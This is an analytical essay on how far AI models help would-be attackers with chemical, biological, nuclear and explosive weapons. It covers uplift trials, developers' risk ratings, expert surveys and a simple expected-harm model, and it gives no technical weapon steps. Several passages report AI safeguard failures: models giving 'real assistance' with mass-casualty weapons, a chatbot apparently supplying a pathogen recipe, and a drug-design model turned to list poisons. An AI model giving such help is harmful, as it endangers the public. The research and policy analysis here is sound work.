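High test scores did not predict success in the laboratory. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. Participants in the trial could use o3, and most still failed. The higher scores of 2026 models are therefore weak evidence, on their own, that a beginner would now succeed.

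But the trial is also weak evidence that a beginner would still fail. Some of the problems were errors that better models could avoid, such as wrong sequences. Others came from how people used the models. For example, two in five AI users never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. People who have used chatbots for longer may do better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and no comparable laboratory result for 2026 models is public.

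The trial also removed two of the four barriers. Participants worked in a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial's result applies only to the skill barrier. A real novice would also have to get past the other barriers, which would make success less likely with or without AI.

Forecasters seem to have taken those other barriers into account. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the study found a fivefold uplift. That would be a serious increase, but much smaller than the uplift itself. The same forecasters had expected 12 per cent of participants to finish the core sequence without AI and 27 per cent with it, far more than actually did, so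 their outbreak estimate deserves some caution.

### Larger gains on a screen

AI improves people's performance more on tasks done entirely on a computer. Chan and colleagues describe eight sets of computer-based biology tasks on which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They warn against comparing such figures directly with laboratory results, because the studies measure different things. A beginner who gets a correct answer on a computer may still be unable to carry out the next step of a project.

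Earlier tests found much smaller gains, even on written tasks. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI ran a study of 100 people and found that GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain over internet access. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between biological attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. The contrast suggests that newer models help more with written work, but the tasks also changed, which may explain part of the difference.

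Automation could extend some of these gains to laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by an AI model. In another case, junior researchers edited genes successfully with help from an AI system that planned the work, but they were already researchers and had a working laboratory. Chan and colleagues think people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, since they can ask more precise questions and recognise a bad answer.

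### Attack plans in four fields

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) cover more routes in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, but they tested only written plans. They asked 527 non-experts to write a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack plan. One group used an unreleased AI model from the start, a second had only ordinary internet search, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then used the model to revise it. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped with.

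The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, counted a gain as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons and was at least a tenth of the scoring scale. The gain also had to appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard, so the one confirmed gain concerns dirty bombs, which are not one of the four routes compared here.

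The biological and nuclear plans showed no meaningful improvement from using the model. In the revised chemical plans, the model improved the non-scientific parts but not the science. The nuclear participants had to plan how to acquire and smuggle material, so their results provide no evidence about whether AI could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

The quality of the AI's instructions did not predict these results. Specialists rated the instructions as expert-level in 69 per cent of the chemical cases, 68 per cent of the radiological ones and 19 per cent of the biological ones. Yet the radiological plans improved enough to count as uplift, while the chemical plans did not. Perhaps the chemical participants could find equally good information with a search engine, or couldn't use what the model told them. Either way, finding that a model gives expert-level answers does not show that it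 provides uplift.

The standard was strict, so a plan that missed it may still have improved somewhat. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked. Amazon had a commercial interest in the findings, although it published an unwelcome one. According to Gupta and colleagues, the developers then changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer crossed the thresholds when retested.

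### A human study for biology and a quiz for chemistry

Developers test biology more thoroughly than chemistry, and many publish nothing on nuclear weapons. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a recent example. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. The company assessed Beam's biological risk with four sets of questions, two computer-based design tasks, a test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and a study with human participants.

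That study gave 20 people without a science background five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus from the past. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one person earned about 85 per cent of the Kimi group's total.

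Reflection AI concludes that neither Beam nor Kimi materially helps novices in biology. The scores are consistent with that, but nobody in the study worked without AI, so it could not measure how much either model helped. It found only that Beam's users did no better than Kimi's. The company acknowledges that the sample was small and the result was not statistically significant. It says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

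For chemistry, the main published evidence is a test of 408 multiple-choice questions. Beam answered 62.4 per cent correctly, compared with 78.2 per cent for the best of the other models and 25 per cent expected from guessing. Reflection AI notes that a higher score does not demonstrate the ability to make or use a chemical weapon. The company gave Beam the same risk rating for chemistry as for biology, "Limited". An outside evaluation also supported the chemistry rating, but the company describes no human study. Reflection AI gives no nuclear rating because its other two risk categories are cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI.

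osint4cbrne, in *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a newsletter article, argues that this imbalance is common. Because developers often use biology to stand in for chemistry, a model's chemical ability could rise without anyone noticing. The article is one writer's opinion, but Beam fits the pattern. The results of Gupta and colleagues also suggest that the two fields should not share a test, given how much more often the specialists found expert-level instruction in chemistry than in biology.

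### What developers' ratings mean

Most large developers define capability thresholds and decide whether each new model has reached them. OpenAI has applied its "High" level for biology and chemistry since July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. The company called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The rating reflects a decision to add protections, so it shouldn't count as a measurement of uplift.

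Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns help with novel ones. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), its report on testing the two models, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers without its protections, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. A model can therefore give some attackers substantial help and still fall below a developer's threshold.

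Outsiders often can't tell where AI developers' risk thresholds lie. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe", with no method given for measuring them.

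Several developers also compare their models with competitors' models. Reflection AI's "Limited" rating, for example, means that Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. This is a reasonable way to decide whether one more release makes a difference, but if every developer compares its new model only with the latest rival, total risk can grow without any single release counting as an increase.

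Developers publish least about nuclear weapons, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the American nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, whose staff can test a model against classified information that the company is not allowed to see. In August 2025 the two organisations announced a filter that distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with about 96 per cent accuracy in early tests. Little has been made public about how much the model would help someone without the filter.

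### What specialists expected in 2025

Bajema and Zarka's survey is useful here because it covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons together. It had about 150 questions, and respondents answered only the parts they knew about. Core questions received 17 to 34 answers on chemical weapons, 29 to 53 on biological and 20 to 42 on nuclear. The researchers also held interviews and a workshop. Their findings by stage were roughly as follows.

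| Stage | Chemical | Biological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Faster search for possible agents | Faster early design, which still needs laboratory tests | Help with simulation, limited by secret data |
| Acquisition | Help in working out what is needed | Similar help, limited by supplier checks | Some help with supply chains, but none in replacing fissile material |
| Production | Better process control, but handling still takes skill | Automation, mostly for well-resourced actors | Some savings in making components |
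| Weaponisation | Some design help, but practical work remains | Little help, partly for lack of data | Some design help, mainly for states |
| Delivery | Help with planning | Help with planning, but conditions are unpredictable | Help with missile guidance, for states |

The respondents expected AI to have its largest near-term effects in planning, operational support and disinformation, which matter more once an attacker has a weapon than while they are trying to make one. They thought AI was "an accelerator, not an equaliser": it speeds up people who already have expertise and resources but does not bring novices up to their level. They expected the biggest gains in biology to go to state programmes and to scientists who lack weapons knowledge, and in chemistry to people with some chemical training.

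These are opinions, mostly from the United States and allied countries, and each answer came from a small number of people. The paper usually reports what "most" or "a majority" of respondents thought and seldom gives percentages. It appeared in September 2025 after a year of work, so the answers predate all the models of 2026. Expert opinion about AI can also be very wrong. The experts who made forecasts for the laboratory trial expected too much success, so there is no reason to assume that specialists always underestimate AI.

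The survey does offer a testable prediction. If AI is an accelerator, people with some training should gain more from it than novices. Hong and colleagues looked for this difference in the cell-growing task and found none, but nearly all their participants were beginners. A trial that included graduate students or laboratory technicians would be a better test.

### Design tools and the distance to a product

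Chatbots mostly help people do things that others already know how to do. Specialised design tools propose new molecules or genetic sequences, so they are more likely to help experts. The best-known warning is an experiment that scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, did for a Swiss government institute and published in 2022. They reversed the goal of an AI model that searched for safe drugs, so that it looked for poisons. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidates, including some known chemical warfare agents.

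The experiment showed how easily someone with the right skills could turn a helpful tool to a harmful purpose, but it did not produce a weapon. In CTC Sentinel, Bergen cites the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, who pointed out that a molecule on a list may be impossible to make, unstable or ineffective. Drug companies search in the same way and find few useful products among millions of candidates. A shortage of poisons was also not what held back Aum Shinrikyo or the Islamic State.

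In biology, scientists at Stanford University used AI models trained on DNA to design complete viruses that infect bacteria but not people. They then made the viruses in a laboratory, and sixteen worked. Chan and colleagues know of no published case in which researchers have made and tested a new human pathogen designed by AI. To be dangerous, such a pathogen would need several further properties, such as the ability to spread between people.

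Chan and colleagues cite work suggesting that one of the Stanford models produces viable viruses only when its designs stay close to known ones, so current tools may be unable to design very new viruses. But a close relative of a dangerous virus could still be dangerous, and for that reason the model's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later trained it on some of those viruses and recovered a modest part of the missing ability, so leaving out data raises a barrier, but not a permanent one.

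Access to AI tools for biology is also loosely controlled. Chan and colleagues describe a survey that counted 1,107 of these tools in 76 countries. The surveyors examined 57 leading tools closely, and 61.5 per cent of those they considered potentially dangerous were fully open source, so anyone could copy and change them. Most people who download such a tool will still need training to use it and a laboratory to test what it produces, but neither is much of an obstacle for a well-equipped expert.

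### How attackers have used AI

Some of the clearest evidence of actual use comes from Boko Haram, a Nigerian armed group with long experience of bombs. Bergen reports that Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members, who had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Members of the Islamic State had also trained them in person. None of this involved chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

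Former fighters may misremember or exaggerate, but the interviews are good evidence that the group found AI worth learning to use. They are much weaker evidence of uplift. Boko Haram was making bombs long before chatbots existed, and Bergen does not report whether its newer devices worked better. AI may mainly have saved its members time. The training also suggests that these groups still teach new skills face to face, including how to use chatbots.

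Official records describe individual attackers in the United States also using AI to research explosives. In January 2025, a soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and OpenAI said the answers contained information already available on the internet. In May, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. According to a federal complaint, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Each attack killed only the attacker.

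Police records show what a person asked, but seldom what that person could have done without the answer. They also leave out people who asked a chatbot for help, got a refusal or a useless reply, and gave up. Police cases involving chatbots will probably become more common simply because more people use chatbots, so an increase would not prove that bombs had become easier to make.

The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tested models directly, putting questions about mass-casualty weapons to 27 of them. According to Bergen's summary, 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" with making such a weapon or planning an attack. This is a poor result for model safeguards, and it suggests that a determined user could switch from one model to another with weaker safeguards.

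It is harder to say how much those answers would help an attacker. Tech Against Terrorism examined what the models wrote, whereas Gupta and colleagues examined what people did with a model's help and found material uplift in only one of four fields. Both findings could be correct, because a novice may receive information that no search engine would have found and still be unable to use it to make a better plan. An experienced reader might get more out of the same answer.

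### The barrier that nobody tests

For good legal and ethical reasons, none of these researchers asked anyone to obtain restricted material. Hong and colleagues supplied everything, and the people who wrote attack plans only had to describe how they would get what they needed. Studies of AI help therefore provide the most evidence about whether AI helps with skill and the least about whether it helps people obtain material, even though obtaining material is the step that stops people on some routes.

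The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds back people with AI help. For nuclear weapons, records of fissile material provide a partial answer without testing any AI model. Chemistry and biology have no equivalent, because many of the materials have lawful uses and a supplier's check may be the main obstacle. No public study shows how often a beginner with good advice would get past such a check.

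## Where would AI help matter first?

AI help probably matters earliest for explosives, because attackers have already turned to chatbots for help with them. Measured by expected deaths, it probably matters most for biological weapons, although that judgement depends on a kind of epidemic that no attacker has yet caused. Measured by number of attacks, the best guess is conventional weapons, which include explosives, if AI makes any real difference to the people who use them. Specialists who disagree about priorities sometimes mean different things by "first", but they also disagree about facts, especially about who can make use of AI help.

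### A model with two barriers

Suppose an attacker has to pass the skill barrier and then all the others, which here means material, equipment, delivery and avoiding arrest. The chance of success is the chance of passing the skill barrier multiplied by the chance of passing the rest. If AI helps only with skill, its effect is:

gain in success = rise in the chance of passing the skill barrier × chance of passing all the others

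The increase in expected harm is this gain multiplied by the number of people a successful attack would harm. Expected harm is an average over many attempts, most of which might harm nobody. The table applies the formula to one attempt on each of three routes. The routes are unnamed because the numbers are invented.

| Route | Chance of passing the skill barrier, without and with AI | Chance of passing all the others | People harmed by a success | Gain in success | Gain in expected harm |
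|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 50 |
| C | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 0.00001 | 1 |

AI help adds 25 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts on A, five per 1,000 on B, and one per 100,000 on C. It therefore adds the most attacks on A but the most expected harm on B, where the increase in expected harm is 200 times that on A. C ranks first on neither measure, even though AI improves skill as much there as on B and a successful attack would be ten times worse.

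On A, most attackers already have the skill they need, so perfect advice would add only 0.05 to their chance of success. On C, the other barriers stop almost everyone, and an attacker with perfect skill would have only a one in 10,000 chance of success. Help with skill adds least where attackers already have enough of it or where something else, such as scarce material, stops them.

AI doubles the chance of success on both B and C, so "AI doubles the risk" would be an accurate headline for either, but the increase in expected harm is 50 times larger on B. A relative figure means little without the starting chance and the likely harm.

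The table also leaves out how often people try each route. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. If attackers tried A more than 200 times as often as B, A would also lead by expected harm. A ratio of that size is plausible. The Institute for Economics & Peace's count of terrorist attacks in 2025 is roughly 170 times the yearly average in the University of Maryland's record of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events, though the two counts use different definitions.

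### When the other barriers move

Suppose B's other barriers get easier, so that the chance of passing them rises by 20 per cent a year for five years, from 0.05 to about 0.124. The expected harm that AI adds then rises from 50 to about 124, even though the AI system has not improved, because more of the people who receive its advice can act on it.

A control that halves the chance of passing the other barriers would cut the gain to about 62, which is still above its starting point of 50. To bring the gain back to 50, the control would have to cut that chance by about 60 per cent. Unlike a filter on one company's model, the control would also work against attackers who use another model or no AI.

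Nobody knows how fast the barriers to a biological weapon are weakening. The falling price of synthetic DNA is a poor measure of this because an attacker needs other things besides DNA.

C's other barriers would have to become 50 times easier to pass before AI added as much expected harm for C as it now does for B. A single theft could have that effect for one group, if it gave them the material they lacked. C's low ranking is an average over everyone who might try, so it would be a poor guide to the danger from a group that already had the material.

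### What the model gets wrong

The model treats skill and the other barriers as independent, but they are often correlated. A trained scientist may have a job that gives access to material and equipment, so people who pass the skill barrier are probably more likely than average to pass the rest. Anterola and colleagues account for this by using separate figures for each class of actor and, for each stage, the chance of success among people who have passed all the earlier stages, which makes the multiplication exact.

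The figures for a novice who passes the skill barrier only because of AI are still hard to choose, because that person has the knowledge but not the job. If such novices had a 0.01 chance of passing B's other barriers, instead of 0.05, the expected harm added by AI would fall from 50 to 10.

An actor may also have more than one possible source for the same thing. If each of three sources offers an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of getting it from at least one is about 14 per cent. Anterola and colleagues warn that using a single small probability for such a stage understates the risk. It can also make a control look more effective than it is, because closing one of the three sources completely would only reduce the chance from 14 to about 10 per cent.

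The assumption that AI helps only with skill is also doubtful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems can provide information relevant to various steps in making chemical and biological weapons, and the specialists Bajema and Zarka surveyed expected some help with acquisition and planning. Suppose AI doubled both the chance of passing B's skill barrier and the chance of passing all its other barriers. The chance of success would rise from 0.005 to 0.02, and expected harm would rise by 150, three times the increase from skill alone. For C, the same changes would increase expected harm by only 3, compared with 1 from skill alone.

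Actors can also switch routes. An attacker who chooses A without AI has a 45 per cent chance of success and an expected harm of 4.5. If the prospect of AI help leads that attacker to try B instead, the chance of success falls to 1 per cent but the expected harm rises to 100. Such switches would reduce the number of successful attacks, since 99 in 100 attempts at B would harm nobody, but they would increase expected harm. A new control on B could send attackers back to A, which would increase successful attacks and reduce expected harm.

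AI could also change how many people try or how much harm a successful attempt does, and the fuller formula allows for both. AI might give a government with an existing weapons programme a more harmful weapon or a faster programme, and the two-barrier model would miss most of that gain. The model also leaves out defenders, who can use AI to detect attacks or develop treatments.

### One scenario with real estimates

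Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, replaced invented numbers with estimates for one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Righetti wrote the paper for GovAI, a non-profit that studies how to govern AI. The paper uses six quantities: the number of people at each level of education, the share who could make a virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance the disease would spread, and the number of deaths if it did. The estimates draw on past cases, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews.

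Righetti then supposed that AI enabled another 10 per cent of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The estimated annual chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths rose from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, with medians of 2,000 and 8,000.

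These averages are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 per cent range is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year with AI help and 146 to 35,000 without it, so the two ranges overlap. There was no sign of the rise in skill that the scenario assumes in the laboratory trial with 153 beginners, at least with mid-2025 models. Anterola and colleagues concluded in 2026 that the evidence on biology was too thin to support any numerical threshold.

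The calculation still helps show which assumptions matter. In Righetti's scenario, the number of people able to make a virus and avoid being stopped grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold. This is mainly because Righetti assumes that people with less training are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates, even though AI help doubles their rate of attempts. A different assumption about how likely novices are to try would change the result, even with the same facts about AI.

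*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends separately estimating the risk without AI, the effect of AI and the damage. This makes it easier to replace one doubtful figure without discarding the rest. Righetti has put a version of the model online so that readers can replace figures themselves.

Many of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that no single technical step stops every attempt at a biological attack, and that removing one would not make success certain. Removing several could multiply the risk. This fits better with a model that multiplies the chances of success at each step than with one that assumes a single binding constraint. The single-constraint model may suit nuclear weapons more than biological ones.

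### Biology first, because expertise is the main cost

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an online essay, argues that AI can replace scarce experts but not scarce materials, so it should help most with weapons whose main cost is expertise. Even with free technical advice, someone who wanted a nuclear weapon would still have to pay for enrichment and heavy industry. According to the essay, a non-state group could afford the remaining costs of a biological weapon.

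The long record of groups that never obtained fissile material gives good support to the point about nuclear weapons. The case for putting biology ahead of chemistry is weaker, because the essay says expertise is the main barrier to biological, chemical and cyber weapons alike. It also says that the most effective chemical weapons need ingredients that governments control tightly, which is a material barrier. If biology comes first, it is mostly because a contagious disease could do much more harm.

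A cheap laboratory can still be hard to set up unnoticed. The essay's argument holds only if the other barriers are low in every respect, including the risk of detection.

The essay's main example is Aum Shinrikyo. The essay blames the cult's failures on a poor understanding of its weapons and claims that technical help would have made them "many orders of magnitude more lethal". Good advice might well have corrected some mistakes, such as growing a vaccine strain of anthrax that could not have killed many people, but written advice may not have made up for the scientists' lack of practice. The claim about lethality is also hard to believe for the subway attack, where an increase of three orders of magnitude would have meant 14,000 deaths on a few trains.

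Peter Bergen raises a similar concern in CTC Sentinel, drawing on the history of terrorism. He thinks AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens in ways earlier militants could not, and he takes the threat more seriously because the leaders of AI companies are warning about it themselves.

Those leaders know their systems well, but their warnings are not independent evidence. One warning Bergen quotes is about AI systems outperforming virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, but high scores on such questions did not predict success in the laboratory trial. His own history also gives a reason for doubt, since terrorists usually keep to methods that work. In the fuller formula, this means few attempts on a route like B, however much AI improves the odds of each one. One visible success could change this, because terrorists "are often capable adopters",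 according to two scholars he quotes.

### Are chemical and explosive attacks neglected?

Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that AI safety work concentrates too much on a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus. They want more attention paid to chemical weapons, improvised explosives, diseases that don't spread between people, and attacks by organised groups and states. They say that testing whether AI helps with viruses cannot replace testing for these other threats, because the technical steps differ.

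They open with a demonstration that may help explain how the imbalance arose. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, carried a small sealed container of test tubes into a government building next to the White House. The tubes held ingredients for a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and he said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Casagrande is a scientist who could tell a good answer from a bad one, so the demonstration is weak evidence about what a novice could do.

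Developers' tests, such as those by Reflection AI, are good evidence that chemistry is neglected. Developers' written policies are more balanced, since the thresholds that Anterola and colleagues quote from Anthropic and OpenAI name both chemical and biological weapons. But the risk model that Anterola and colleagues build from those thresholds covers only biological attacks.

Righetti chose to focus on lone attackers and epidemics because epidemics could kill more people than most other attacks, and because lone attackers are among the least capable actors now, which leaves more room for AI to make a difference. Righetti also says that other scenarios need their own analysis. The choice is sensible for one paper, but if every researcher makes it, nobody will study the other scenarios.

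Hersman and Nelson also call the neglected threats "more probable", without giving figures. History supports them for attacks in general, at least on explosives and chemicals. The claim about AI is harder to support, because a common kind of attack may not involve AI at all. A knife attack doesn't require a chatbot's help, and an experienced bomb-maker may need it only to save time.

A novice trying to make explosives could gain more from AI than the table suggests. Route A assumes a 0.90 chance of passing the skill barrier, which is probably too high for a novice, since Europol finds that many attackers lack experience. If the novice's chance were 0.30 and AI raised it to 0.50, the overall chance of success would rise by 0.10, four times the figure in the table. So the case for testing AI help with explosives depends partly on which attackers the tester has in mind.

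Their last argument is that a person who asks AI about a chemical or explosive attack today may be practicing for a biological one. This is possible, but they cite no case of it. Most people who plan a bombing presumably intend to carry it out, not to practice for a biological attack, and that intent is reason enough to notice them.

### Weapons that already exist

Arnold and Mauroni would put current state programmes and known weapons ahead of hypothetical ones. They contrast the headlines about AI and bioweapons with Russia's use of chloropicrin in Ukraine and what they describe as the Chinese military's fundamental rethinking of biological warfare. They accept that concerns about AI "may be valid", but don't want them to take priority over existing threats until analysts have a proper threat assessment or some other basis for decisions beyond a proof of concept.

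Their argument is mostly about money and expertise. They say the Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has been roughly flat for 20 years, so each new threat on the list leaves less for the others. That is a good reason to be careful about adding threats, but it doesn't show that AI help would matter less for a future weapon than for an existing one.

The choice is also less stark outside the defence budget. An AI company can't stop Russia from using a choking agent, but it can test its own model and restrict dangerous answers. However, companies, regulators and defence ministries do compete for the few specialists who understand these weapons.

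Waiting for firm evidence makes sense when mistakes are small and easy to correct, but a mistake that led to a pandemic would be large and hard to correct. An extreme response to an exaggerated threat can also be disastrous. Bergen recalls that the Bush administration discounted al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001, then went to war in 2003 over Iraqi weapons that did not exist. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members.

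Screening DNA orders or testing a chatbot costs very little compared with a war, so a government can justify it on weaker evidence. Arnold and Mauroni are more persuasive about large defence programmes than about these cheap measures.

### Novices, specialists and states

The experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed thought states with strong technical expertise would gain the most from AI. States can train special-purpose models on secret data and employ people who recognise a wrong answer. Novices have to rely on public models, whose output is sometimes made up. Many of the experts added that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice.

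In discussing trends in biological and chemical weapons, the same study instead finds that "mid-level actors", who have some scientific training, benefit most. The two findings may be compatible, because one comes from interviews about weapons in general and the other covers only biological and chemical weapons, but they suggest different priorities. The respondents may also know state programmes better than they know lone attackers, because a Pentagon agency sponsored the study and the researchers sought out experts who advise governments.

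Other writers put more weight on novices. Zhang points out that an expert needs only a little help from AI, while a novice may depend on it for tasks an expert finds routine. Chan and colleagues think states may gain less in relative terms. But they think even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms, because states can combine it with specialist staff, their own data and advanced laboratories.

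The difference between relative and absolute gains explains much of this disagreement. Suppose AI raises an expert team's chance of passing the skill barrier from 0.60 to 0.66, and the team has a 0.3 chance of passing the other barriers. Its chance of success rises by 0.018. If AI raises a novice's chance of passing the skill barrier tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, and the novice has a 0.05 chance of passing the others, the novice's chance of success rises by only 0.00045. Helping one expert team therefore adds as much risk as helping 40 novices, although each novice's relative gain is far larger.

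Novices would add more risk in total than expert teams if the novices trying to make such a weapon outnumbered the expert teams trying by more than 40 to 1. There are far more novices than experts, but few of either want to make such a weapon, and nobody has a good count of those who do. Better tests of AI would help settle how much each group gains from AI, but not how many people in each group would try.

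People with some training may gain more from AI help than beginners or experts, though the main laboratory trial could not test this because it recruited beginners. A larger gain for this group would matter for model safeguards, because a trained person's questions may look much like an ordinary researcher's.

A government can build its own AI system or run an open-weight model, so a company's filters will do little to stop it. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) draws on five workshops about how AI changes these threats from both states and non-state actors. The workshops produced a list of research priorities, including crisis management and deterrence, which are the usual ways of restraining governments.

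### Three meanings of "first"

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures for A, B and C, because people who count attacks can choose different routes from people who count expected harm. For each position, the table gives the measure that seems closest to it and a factual claim that could prove it wrong.

| Position | Closest measure of "first" | Factual claim it needs |
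|---|---|---|
| Biology first | Expected deaths | AI can supply much of the missing expertise |
| More attention to chemical and explosive attacks | Number of attacks | AI makes these attacks more likely to succeed |
| Existing weapons and state programmes first | Date | Threats from AI-made weapons are still hypothetical |
| Skilled actors and states first | Expected deaths, through the gain per actor | Novices can't put AI advice into practice |

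Conventional weapons are the strongest candidate for where AI help would matter earliest, because attackers have used AI for help with explosives and no comparable use is publicly known for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But the first recorded use isn't necessarily the first time AI made an attacker more capable. When AI help starts to matter also depends on how developers release their models. Anterola and colleagues assume that a model can expose the public to more harm if its weights are open than if it is available only through a company's interface, because users can copy an open-weight model and remove its protections.

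The large number of conventional attacks is another, less clear reason to expect AI help to matter there first. People attempt so many that slightly raising each one's chance of success could add more successful attacks than greatly raising it for a weapon people seldom try to use. But AI might barely raise that chance, because stabbings, shootings and vehicle attacks need little technical skill. Chemical attacks are rarer, and a crude one needs less skill than a sophisticated one, so AI might add a few small attacks without making a mass-casualty attack much more likely.

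Ranking by expected deaths puts biology first only if attackers could cause an epidemic. If a successful attack on B harmed 50 people instead of 10,000, B's gain in expected harm would be 0.25, the same as A's. The case for putting biology first therefore applies mainly to contagious diseases, and may not apply to toxins or to bacteria that don't spread between people.

Nuclear weapons rank last on all three measures for non-state actors, as long as those actors can't get fissile material. The ranking is less certain for states, because a government that already has the material could use AI to save time or improve a design.

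Lawmakers have already partly chosen a measure. Anterola and colleagues report that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, define catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or by more than $1 billion in damage. Under California's law, the harm must come from a single incident. A hundred separate bombings that each injured ten people would each fall below that threshold, although together they would injure 1,000 people.
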